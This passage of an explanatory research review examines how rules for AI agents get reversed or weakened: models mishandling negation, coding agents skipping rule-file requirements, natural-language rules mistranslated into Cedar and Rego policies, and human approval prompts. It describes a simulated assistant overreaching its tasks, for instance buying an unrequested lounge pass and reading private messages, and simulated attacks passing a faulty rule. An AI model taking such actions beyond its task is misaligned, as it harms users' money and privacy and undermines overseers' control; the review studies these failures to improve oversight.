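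Studies of what happens inside smaller open models support the second explanation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with one right and one wrong ending. The models gave the right ending the higher probability 92% to 97% of the time without the negation and only 45% to 58% with it, about as good as guessing. Yet adding the "not" shifted the odds towards the right ending in at least 95% of cases, so the models did process the word, but its effect was often too small to change the answer.

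A model processes text in a series of layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers combine "not" with the word after it into a new meaning, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". These layers also suppress "gas". Some later layers then promote words that usually go with the negated word. Switching off parts of those later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

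Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the same contest for explicit bans. An open model with 7 billion parameters had to answer in one word, after an instruction not to use the most obvious word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without using "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give that word with no ban. The chance of breaking the ban was then roughly

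p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)),

which is about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use.

Rana found that in most failures, where the model used a forbidden word, the ban had lowered the word's probability, but by too little. In 27% of failures the ban raised the probability, which gives some support to the popular explanation that naming a forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it. However, the ban also raised the probability in 13% of the cases where the model successfully avoided the word.

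The test is also harsher than most real prohibitions. When the rule forbids the only correct one-word answer, such as "Paris", the model has to break the rule or give a wrong answer. An agent that may not push code can usually stop and report that it hasn't pushed. The test is more like the situation of an agent whose task seems impossible without the forbidden action.

### Prohibitions in working agents

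All the results so far come from single answers. A few studies have watched agents follow rules while they carry out a task, and the most direct test of wording is Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* They added one rule to the end of the instruction file in 86 programming tasks. The rule required a marker comment in every function (a named block of code) that the agent added or changed. It came in four wordings:

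- direct: add the comment to every function you add or modify
- with a reason: the same, because an audit system uses the comment
- conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment
- prohibitive: never add or modify a function without the comment

The table shows how often the agent put the comment in every function it touched:

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
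|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0% |

For Opus 5, the difference between the direct and prohibitive wordings could be due to chance. For Sonnet 5, the prohibitive version did far worse. But "never … without" is a double negative that requires an action, so the experiment shows the drawback of phrasing a requirement as a ban, not that agents ignore simple bans such as "never delete the backups". Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence per style, so another "never" sentence might do better.

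Sonnet 5 solved all of Bao and colleagues' puzzles, so it was probably able to understand "never … without". Tsuchida and colleagues excluded sessions in which no function changed. An agent that read the rule as a ban on changing functions would have produced such a session, but these were about as common under the prohibitive wording (74 of 1,032) as under the direct one (72 of 1,032). The agents went on changing functions and left out the comment. They probably overlooked the rule or gave it little weight while they worked on something else, rather than reading it backwards.

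A broader test found no general weakness with prohibitions. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 to 35 rules in each of 60 programming tasks and checked 12 models on each rule separately. The models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or capped something and 23.8% of those that required something or set a minimum. The two groups contained different rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, and another model made most of the judgements. Still, a serious general problem with "not" should have led the models to break more of the prohibitions.

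In tests by Huang and colleagues, every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed its usual behaviour than on the whole set of rules. To help label the rules, they ran the tasks without a rule and recorded what the models did unprompted. This matches Rana's results for forbidden words, and *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a gap of 9.3 points for rules of this kind when models write code. It suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because a ban requires the model to suppress something it was about to do.

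Session length may also affect whether a model follows a prohibition. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that some models stopped following "never" rules about formatting as a scripted session grew longer, but kept following rules that required something.

### How people phrase their rules

Developers report writing bans to correct an AI's mistakes. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 software projects and surveyed 99 developers. In the survey, 78% said they changed their rules for this reason, typically by adding a new negative rule rather than editing an old one. In the projects' records, however, most changes added context or detail. Developers may remember the corrections better.

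A ban added after a mistake targets something the model tends to do, and models follow such bans least reliably. But changing rules does seem to help. In 160 changes that Cai and colleagues checked, the share of project files that complied rose from 49% to 72%.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, quotes several prohibitions from their built-in instructions. OpenCode's agent must "never create files unless they're absolutely necessary". Claude Code's instructions include "do not propose changes to code you haven't read". Both sentences contain two negatives, much like the wording that did so badly with Sonnet 5. "Read code before proposing changes to it" would express the second without any. Several of the agents' instructions also capitalize words such as NEVER, which makes the ban more prominent but doesn't clarify what it covers.

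Most research on rule files sorts the rules by subject. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), for instance, groups the rules for the code editor Cursor into project information, conventions, guidelines and directions for the model. Tsuchida and colleagues took their four wordings from an earlier study that did classify style. None of these studies counts how many prohibitions can be read in more than one way, and it is unknown how often real rule files contain wording like "all tools are not allowed".

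Adding a ban without editing the older rules can also leave contradictory instructions. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models conflicting rules in different places. Rules in the developer's system prompt, the project's file and the user's message did equally well on average, even though the user's message came last in the text the model received. All three usually prevailed over rules in tool descriptions. If an author adds "never email customers" to the description of an email tool, the agent may therefore follow an older line in the project file that tells it to keep customers informed.

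## Turning plain-language rules into enforced ones

A model that reads a prohibition at the start of a task may overlook it later. One remedy is to have a model translate the rule once, before the agent starts, into policy code that software enforces. The rule can still be written as an ordinary sentence, and its enforcement no longer depends on the agent remembering it, but the translation can reverse the rule's meaning.

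### From a sentence to a decision

Amazon offers this as a feature called Policy in AgentCore. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against rules in Cedar, and authors can describe those rules in English. In one of AWS's examples, the sentence allows people with a certain permission to transfer funds if the amount is less than $10,000. Leaving out the check on the person, the resulting code is roughly this:

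```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 10000 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so a $15,000 transfer fails by default. If the author writes "never transfer $10,000 or more", the model should produce a `forbid` rule with the condition `amount >= 10000`. It might write `permit` instead, or keep `forbid` but use `amount < 10000`, which bans the smaller transfers instead. It might also write no rule, because the default already refuses large transfers. If the sentence has two meanings, the model might write correct code for the wrong meaning. In some policy languages, the program that receives the decision can treat a missing answer as permission.

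The author may not be able to catch these mistakes by reading the code. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* describes the feature as suitable for non-technical users.

### One prompt or several steps

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared two ways of using Claude to translate sentences into Rego, Open Policy Agent's language. They used 372 statements from an older research dataset, each naming a person or role, an action and a resource.

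The simple method was a single prompt that asked for Rego code with "default-deny semantics" that kept the original meaning. The structured method first split the text into separate rules, so that "nurses may read prescriptions but not change them" became a permission and a ban. The model then filled in six fields for each rule: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The decision field holds "allow" or "deny", so a person can check a rule's polarity before any code exists. The system compared the fields with a list of the organisation's terms, had the model write the code, and sent errors back to the model up to three times.

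| | One prompt | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Passed every check, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed every check, out of the 77 both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Wrote a deny rule for a ban | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Kept a condition about ownership, such as "their own records" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Kept a condition about status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

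The structured method got about 130 more statements right than the single prompt, and the single prompt had produced no code for about 117 of them. Most of the gap therefore comes from missing policies, which are less serious than reversed ones.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's deny figures of 37.5% and 87.5% rest on only eight bans, so the methods differ by four bans. Even if those four were the only bans on which the methods disagreed, chance alone would make all four favor the same method one time in eight. The structured method's instructions also required an explicit deny rule, whereas the single prompt asked only for a default.

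"Passed every check" means that the code compiled, met a style checker's standards and gave the expected answers on one test that should succeed and one that should fail. The structured system writes both the code and those tests from the same six fields, so if the model puts "allow" in the decision field for a ban, both can be wrong and the code can still pass. The system also adjusts test inputs to fit the conditions in the rule it has just written. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't show that the code means the same as the sentence, and they plan to separate the tests from the code. The 50.3% is therefore better read as the share of statements that became working code than as the share translated correctly.

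### When a missing deny rule matters

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy put the most emphasis on cases where the model translates a ban as `default allow := false` and writes no deny rule. They write that such a policy "enforces nothing", but that depends on the other rules and on the software that reads the result.

Take the rule "nurses may not change prescriptions". The short translation is one line:

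```
default allow := false
```

The full translation adds the ban:

```
default allow := false

deny if {
    input.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "change"
    input.resource == "prescription"
}
```

Later, someone adds a permission for a hospital department:

```
allow if {
    input.department == "cardiology"
    input.resource == "prescription"
}
```

The table shows what happens when a cardiology nurse tries to change a prescription. The last three columns are for software that runs the action under different conditions:

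| Translation | Cardiology permission | Runs if `allow` is true | Runs unless `deny` is true | Runs if `allow` is true and `deny` isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | absent | refused | runs | refused |
| Default only | present | runs | runs | runs |
| Default and deny rule | absent | refused | refused | refused |
| Default and deny rule | present | runs | refused | refused |

If the software checks only `deny`, the short translation enforces nothing. If it checks `allow`, the short translation blocks the nurse and everyone else until someone adds a permission that covers the same action. After that, the two translations differ only if the software also checks `deny`. Testing the ban alone would miss this difference, because both translations block the nurse before the cardiology permission exists.

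The deny rule has no effect in the column where the software reads only `allow`. In Rego, "deny" is only a name, and it doesn't override anything unless the author connects it to the decision, for example by adding `not deny` to every allow rule. A separate `allow if not deny` rule would be a mistake, since it permits everything the ban doesn't cover. The structured method's instructions tell the model not to use that pattern for bans.

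Cedar makes this connection automatically, but a model can still leave the `forbid` out. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of this omission with a music app policy that lets producers download tracks but bans downloads of embargoed tracks. When they deleted the ban, Cedar's analysis tool found that a producer could download an embargoed track, because the general permission for producers covered it.

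AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* blurs the difference between an action that no rule permits and one that a rule forbids. Its example policy has one rule permitting refunds below $500 and another forbidding refunds more than 90 days after the order. According to the post, the gateway will always deny both refunds over $500 and late refunds. That is true of late refunds, but a $700 refund is denied only because no rule permits it. If a colleague adds a rule permitting refunds below $1,000, the $700 refund will go through.

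If a policy permits everything it doesn't ban, omitting a ban immediately allows the action. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Their rule set includes a rule called `default_allow`, which appears to be a general permission. If so, the agent could take any action whose ban the model failed to translate.

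They evaluated their translation by replaying recorded sessions and counting how many it blocked, and they treated more blocks as better. On one set of ordinary tasks, it blocked all 89 sessions in which the agent tried to write something. Many of those blocks may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before any write. But a reversed rule that refused every legitimate write would get the same score.

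### Defects in rules for customer service agents

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, examined the rules a model extracts before any of them reach an agent. They used the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, which come with a standard test for customer service agents. A model read each policy five times and proposed rules, and a program then checked whether each proposal could work with the tools available:

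| Defect in a proposed rule | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to all tools, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Read an input that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Could be satisfied only by a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Required confirmation for actions that change nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked the tool needed to lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The model introduced these mistakes when it translated the written policies. In the last kind, the shop's policy required agents to identify the customer at the beginning of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. Because the blocked tools included the two that look customers up, the agent could never have used any of them. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. After repairs, rejections and the removal of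 duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

None of these checks tests for reversed polarity. In an early version, the model chose whether a rule was a prohibition or a requirement, and for one policy it proposed rules that blocked the permitted case. Yu and colleagues then limited the model to completing "block when …" from a fixed list of conditions and had ordinary code determine the rule type. They report that the inversions disappeared.

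A rule's type matters because the information needed to check its condition may be missing. "Block until the user has confirmed" and "block if the user has not confirmed" sound the same, but in NOMOS the first is a precondition, which blocks the call when the information is missing, and the second is a prohibition, which lets the call through. One set of generated rules was meant to prohibit writing to recipients the user hadn't named, but the condition read an input called `recipient`, while the email tool's input was named `recipients`, so the rule never applied to that tool.

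A similar fault in the rules for a messaging service let 15 of 105 simulated attacks succeed. Yu and colleagues replaced the condition with a broader one that the tools could supply, which stopped all 15. But the agent then completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%, because much of its legitimate work involved channels and links the user hadn't named.

Another reversal came from a telecoms policy that Yu and colleagues used during development. The policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The generated rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one, yet it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues find such mistakes by replaying recorded sessions in which an unrestricted agent completed its task. They flag any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of the calls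 to a particular tool. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49 calls.

That test can detect a reversed rule only if the rule blocks legitimate work. A rule that mistakenly permits what it should forbid blocks nothing in these sessions, so it looks harmless.

Sometimes the translation has to reverse a sentence deliberately. The airline's policy lists four grounds on which an agent can cancel a flight, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours. NOMOS turns this into a rule that blocks cancellation if none of the four applies. "You can cancel if A" implies "you can't cancel if not A" only if the list of grounds is complete, so Yu and colleagues are wrong to call the rule the contrapositive. Treating the list as complete is sensible for an airline's rules but would be wrong for many others. If the text doesn't make clear whether such a list is complete, AutoCedar refers the question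 to a reviewer.

With the finished rules in place, far fewer of the agent's changes to bookings and orders violated the policy:

| | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes, but it didn't complete fewer tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance. It also became significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task. The shop agent's success rate barely changed. The size of the improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" from a customer can cover several announced changes, the airline agent's starting rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

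Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. The gate allows any call that no rule blocks, so it let these violations through.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so that the generated rules weren't used to evaluate themselves. But the two sets shared at least one mistake. The airline doesn't let customers modify basic economy flights, though it does let them move to a better cabin. One tool handles both kinds of change, and both the generated rule and the handwritten one blocked the tool for every basic economy booking, so comparing the two rules could not have revealed the error. Yu and colleagues found it only after a second model reviewed individual refusals and they checked its objections against the records.

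### What Amazon checks

Policy in AgentCore became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). After the model has written a Cedar rule, AWS checks it in two stages. It first confirms that the tools and inputs named in the rule exist. It then treats the rule as a mathematical formula to check whether it allows everything, refuses everything or can never apply. When someone attaches a set of rules to a gateway, AWS also checks the set for conflicts and redundancies. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permitting refunds below $100 for gold customers has no effect because another rule forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers.

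AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents these checks as a way for customers to catch rules that are too permissive or too restrictive before enforcing them. The checks catch extreme cases, but the reversed email rule from the start, which blocked colleagues and let outsiders through, would pass because it refers to real inputs, allows some emails and blocks others. Vatsa and colleagues make the same criticism of the systems from AWS and from Mondl and colleagues, which test for general faults instead of comparing the code with each requirement.

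AWS can also compare two versions of a policy. In its example, a policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items "unless" they include a limited edition. The author then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new version is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused. The analysis labels the new version "More permissive". That label would warn an author who meant to tighten the rule, but the comparison can't help with a first draft because there is no earlier version.

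The remaining checks depend on the author. The model's proposals expire after seven days unless someone turns them into policies, and AWS advises reviewing them first. An author can also run a policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem, but authors can switch this off. The sample command in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* does so with `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so people who copy it will lose the check without having decided to.

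AutoCedar, available as a plugin for Claude Code and Codex, checks the code against the requirements themselves. A model first translates each sentence into a small condition, which a person or another model approves. The system combines the approved conditions into two limits, the minimum set of requests the policy must allow and the maximum set it may allow. The model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis tool proves that it stays within both limits. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks in the opposite direction, by translating the finished policy back into English.

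Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. It produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the code directly. Three runs didn't finish, and the other 19 policies were wrong even though each had passed its proof. In 17 of the 19, the approved conditions required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies.

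## Why rules that permit too much go unnoticed

Someone who used one of AutoCedar's overly permissive policies would find that it allowed everything they needed, and might take that as a sign that the policy was correct.

A rule that refuses too much blocks someone who wanted something done, and that person usually complains. A rule that permits too much has no effect until the agent takes an action the rule's author meant to stop, and even then someone has to recognise that the rules should have stopped it. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this difference when they argued for refusing by default. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe the same difference for server administrators, who may learn of excess access only after an attacker has used it.

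Because overly permissive rules are harder to notice than overly strict ones, organisations also have a distorted picture of their own mistakes. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Policy Misconfigurations Are Hitting Production, CSA Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 515 IT and security professionals. Over the previous year, 65% had at least one serious outage that they blamed on a misconfigured security policy, and 18% reported a security incident or breach. These figures can't show which kind of mistake is more common, because outages are obvious, but respondents could report only the over-permissions they knew about.

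### Repairing only what people complain about

Suppose a policy starts with r over-refusals and p over-permissions, and its author changes it only after complaints. Each complaint leads to a repair that removes one over-refusal. Some repairs grant more than the complaint called for. If a share s of them do, and each of those adds one over-permission, the policy ends up with no over-refusals and

p + s·r

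over-permissions. With ten of each at the start and s = 0.4, the author finishes with 14 over-permissions. The total number of mistakes has fallen from 20 to 14 and the complaints have stopped, so the policy seems to be fixed. If new tasks keep producing new refusals, the over-permissions keep accumulating, because no complaint ever removes one.

An inverted condition is easier to catch than a rule that only permits too much, because it usually causes over-refusals too. With the reversed email rule described earlier, somebody would mention within a day that the agent couldn't write to colleagues. Removing the extra "not" would fix both errors. Deleting the rule would also resolve the complaint, but the agent could then write to anyone.

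Other polarity errors produce no refusals. If a rule's author wrongly believes that the software refuses unlisted actions, or puts a ban where a later permission overrides it, the agent still does all its work without trouble.

### What two audits of firewalls found

Finding over-permissions requires someone to read the rules without waiting for a complaint. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, did this for 37 sets of firewall rules from companies, laboratories and universities. Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale:

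| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 | 84 |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Firewall maker | Check Point | Check Point (54), Cisco (30) |
| Kinds of error counted | 12 | 36 |
| Predicted errors | ln(RC) + 1.5 | 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 |
| Fewer errors in newer software | yes | no |

In the first study, nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80% had a rule that let in any kind of service from outside, and only one firewall had just one error. In the second study, 42% of the firewalls let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread, and more than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination.

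RC and FC measure how complex a rule set is. RC is the sum of the number of rules, the number of named groups of addresses or machines, and the number of pairs of networks the firewall connects. FC gives more weight to the number of connected networks and also works for Cisco's firewalls. According to the two formulas, a tenfold increase in complexity adds about 2.3 errors from the first list and 8 from the second, roughly a fifth of each list.

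Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage. That may be true, but Wool counted each kind of error only once, however often it occurred, so a longer file would score worse even if its author was just as careful with every rule.

The samples probably overstate the problem, since the rules came from organisations that had paid for an audit or for auditing software. Wool co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the software and also paid for the 2026 survey. Both studies counted only errors that let too much through, so they can't show whether over-permissions outnumber over-refusals. Wool also didn't know what each organisation had intended and used standard industry guidelines instead, so some of the "errors" may have been deliberate.

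### Which of those errors could be reversals

Neither study recorded why an administrator had written a rule, but the definitions of the 12 errors in the first study rule some causes in and others out:

| Error | Could a polarity error cause it? |
|---|---|
| Three broad built-in permissions left on (one error each) | yes, if the administrator thought they were off by default |
| No rule to shield the firewall itself | yes, if the administrator thought the firewall already refused such traffic; otherwise a forgotten rule |
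| Two risky groups of services allowed through (one error each) | possibly, through a misjudged default or a ban placed below a broader permission |
| Any service allowed in | unlikely, the condition is too broad |
| Any destination allowed for outgoing traffic | unlikely, "any" includes the company's own servers |
| Named groups with addresses on both sides of the firewall | no, the group is too broad |
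| Unencrypted access to the firewall, too many machines managing it, or outside machines managing it (one error each) | unlikely, more probably a choice made for convenience |

Six of the 12 could therefore be polarity errors, though nobody knows how many were. An inverted condition probably didn't cause any of them, because it would also have blocked traffic the company needed.

The effect of newer software supports this reading. Version 4.1 of Check Point's firewall turned the three built-in permissions off by default. It also added a setup wizard that wrote the shielding rule and a ban on Microsoft's file-sharing services. These changes addressed five errors, all among the six that polarity could explain. The average number of errors fell from 9.63 in older versions to 7.17 in newer ones, although only eight firewalls ran the older versions. Wool suggests that the average fell by less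 than five because organisations that upgraded an existing rule set kept their old settings.

The second study found no improvement with newer versions of either maker's software. All 36 errors in the study came from rules that administrators had written themselves, which better defaults can't correct. Most were too broad, such as a permission for every port or for email to reach more than 256 addresses. The two studies are good evidence that excess permissions survive for years in files that professionals maintain, but they reveal little about how many of those permissions began as reversals.

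### How administrators answer "access denied"

The share s in the calculation above is the chance that a repair grants too much access. Xu and colleagues studied such repairs in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). They examined 486 cases, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues. Shen and colleagues report that 38.1% of the repairs introduced a security mistake. Many administrators worked by trial and error, loosening one setting after another until the request succeeded. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people ask about problems they couldn't solve alone, so routine repairs may introduce fewer mistakes.

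Xu and colleagues blame much of this on error messages that don't explain why access was refused. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a case in which a user couldn't download a file and the server's log recorded only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting called `deny_file`, whose pattern matched the file's name. The administrator tried several other changes first, and some of them opened files to more people. Shen and colleagues also checked five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, 14% to 65% of the places in the code that refuse access write nothing to the log by default.

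They also built Multiview, a program that diagnoses refusals. Multiview turns a server's checks off and on and repeats the refused request to find the rule responsible. It then tries different ways of relaxing that rule, keeps those that grant the least, and lists what else each change would let through. The administrator still has to choose between the remaining changes.

To test Multiview, Shen and colleagues gave 20 people, 11 professionals and nine graduate students, five realistic problems on a virtual server. Each person had Multiview's report for two or three of the problems, and ten people worked on each problem with a report and ten without. A security expert judged the repairs insecure in 44% of attempts without a report and 2% of attempts with one. Participants also finished 62% faster on average when they had a report.

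In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's applications to a graduate programme because only admissions officers had access. Seven of the ten people without a report made an insecure repair. The most common mistake was to add the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, whose members can also read financial records. Others gave access to every student. The volunteer would have been content with a secure repair or an insecure one. Reeder and colleagues saw this danger in procedures that make narrow exceptions difficult, but these seven participants could have made a narrow exception and still chose a broad one.

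Most of these repairs were too broad rather than reversed. In the problem closest to a polarity error, the server refused a legitimate user because whoever configured it had misused the logical operators that join conditions. Four of the ten people without a report made an insecure repair, and none of the ten with a report did.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

If an agent asks before it acts, a person sees the proposed action and should notice excess permissions more easily. Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 people tested how well this works.

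Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as searching an inbox, booking a ride to the airport and inviting a colleague to a meeting. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, and Yan calls these overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Each participant used one of three designs:

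- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automated review.** A model had compared each action with the task beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

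| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, but the gaps were slightly larger among people who joined before this change. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions through.

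The people who wrote rules mostly left the decision for later:

| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach it covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 did so because the participant had just approved them. People with standing rules also approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other groups:

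| Action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
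| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These approvals account for the whole gap. If the rule writers had approved 40% of their prompts, as the people who decided on every action did, their rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach.

Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about private messages, so the people who did were probably more willing to agree. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who didn't get a prompt would have refused, the approval rate would still have been 54% (133 out of 245). Tiredness is also an unlikely reason, since people asked to approve each action saw far more prompts and refused more of them. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions, but the experiment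 didn't test this.

### Why this was not a polarity error

Yan's participants chose "ask", the software asked, and they read a plain description of the action before agreeing to it. The intended effect and the effective permission were both "ask", so none of the 133 approved actions belongs in the set M. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but participants may still have wanted what they approved, such as travel insurance.

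Yan describes the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Before the simulated day, participants said what an assistant should do in eight situations, several close to the overreach they would later see. For 56 of the prompts about overreach, the participant had answered "never" to the matching question but then chosen "ask" as the rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those 56 prompts.

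For three of the categories, "ask" was a sensible choice. A ban on spending, for example, would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the task required. But none of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with them. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they set the rule that the tasks wouldn't require private information, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

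### "Ask" as a middle value

An "ask" rule falls between "allow" and "deny", but how much it prevents depends on the person who answers the prompt. People may refuse more often in real life than in Yan's experiment, where no real money or data was at stake, but they may also refuse less often after months of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure isn't an error rate, but it suggests that approving can become a habit.

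People react to unnecessary prompts much as they do to refusals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that people who tire of prompts can turn to a sandbox or to an option that switches off every prompt. Someone who adjusts rules only when annoyed will therefore tend to change "ask" to "allow". There is little pressure to tighten rules, because a person who has approved an unwanted action without much thought has no refusal to complain about. Yan's participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so those whose rules had blocked the least had no particular reason to tighten them.

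"Ask" works best when the person answering will know something the rule's writer couldn't, such as whether this particular payment is for the ride they ordered. If the writer already knows the answer should be no, "ask" only gives someone a chance to say yes. Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", the interface should show them examples of actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often they would have to decide.

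## Language designs and checks that reduce the mismatch

Yan's suggestion would show people the likely consequences of a rule before they choose it. Designers can also change the policy language so that some polarity errors become impossible to write, or build tools that check finished rules. Researchers have tested few of these language designs with real authors, so the case for most of them rests on argument or experience with earlier products.

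### Rules that only permit or only refuse

If a language has only allow rules, nobody can write "deny" by mistake and no two rules can conflict. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because each rule can only add permissions. Smetters and Good recommended this design after studying how people shared documents at a company, so it has some basis in real use, though none with agents.

The drawback is that policy authors must rewrite every ban as a condition. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) compares several policy languages, including that of Zanzibar, Google's permission system. In Zanzibar's language, an author expresses a ban by granting access to people who are not in some group. The author can't choose the wrong effect but can still leave out the "not". Iyer and colleagues showed that converting many bans this way can also produce far more rules than the author started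 with.

A language can also have only deny rules. Yu and colleagues moved in that direction when they limited their model to completing "block when …", and they report that the inverted rules they had seen earlier disappeared. This is the most direct evidence for using a single polarity, although it concerns rules written by a model and they gave no count. The condition can still be wrong, as in the telecoms rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which also fits the form "block when …".

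In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write rules for agents as conditions for denial. For example, one rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. They compared these rules with a scoring program and with a language model that read the policy. All three classified 20 test scenarios correctly, so the result gives no reason to prefer one form. They also wrote the rules themselves, and tested whether the system recognises unsafe tool use, not whether other people make mistakes when writing rules.

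A language with only deny rules also needs a default of allow, so forgotten rules cause over-permission.

### Both effects with a fixed precedence

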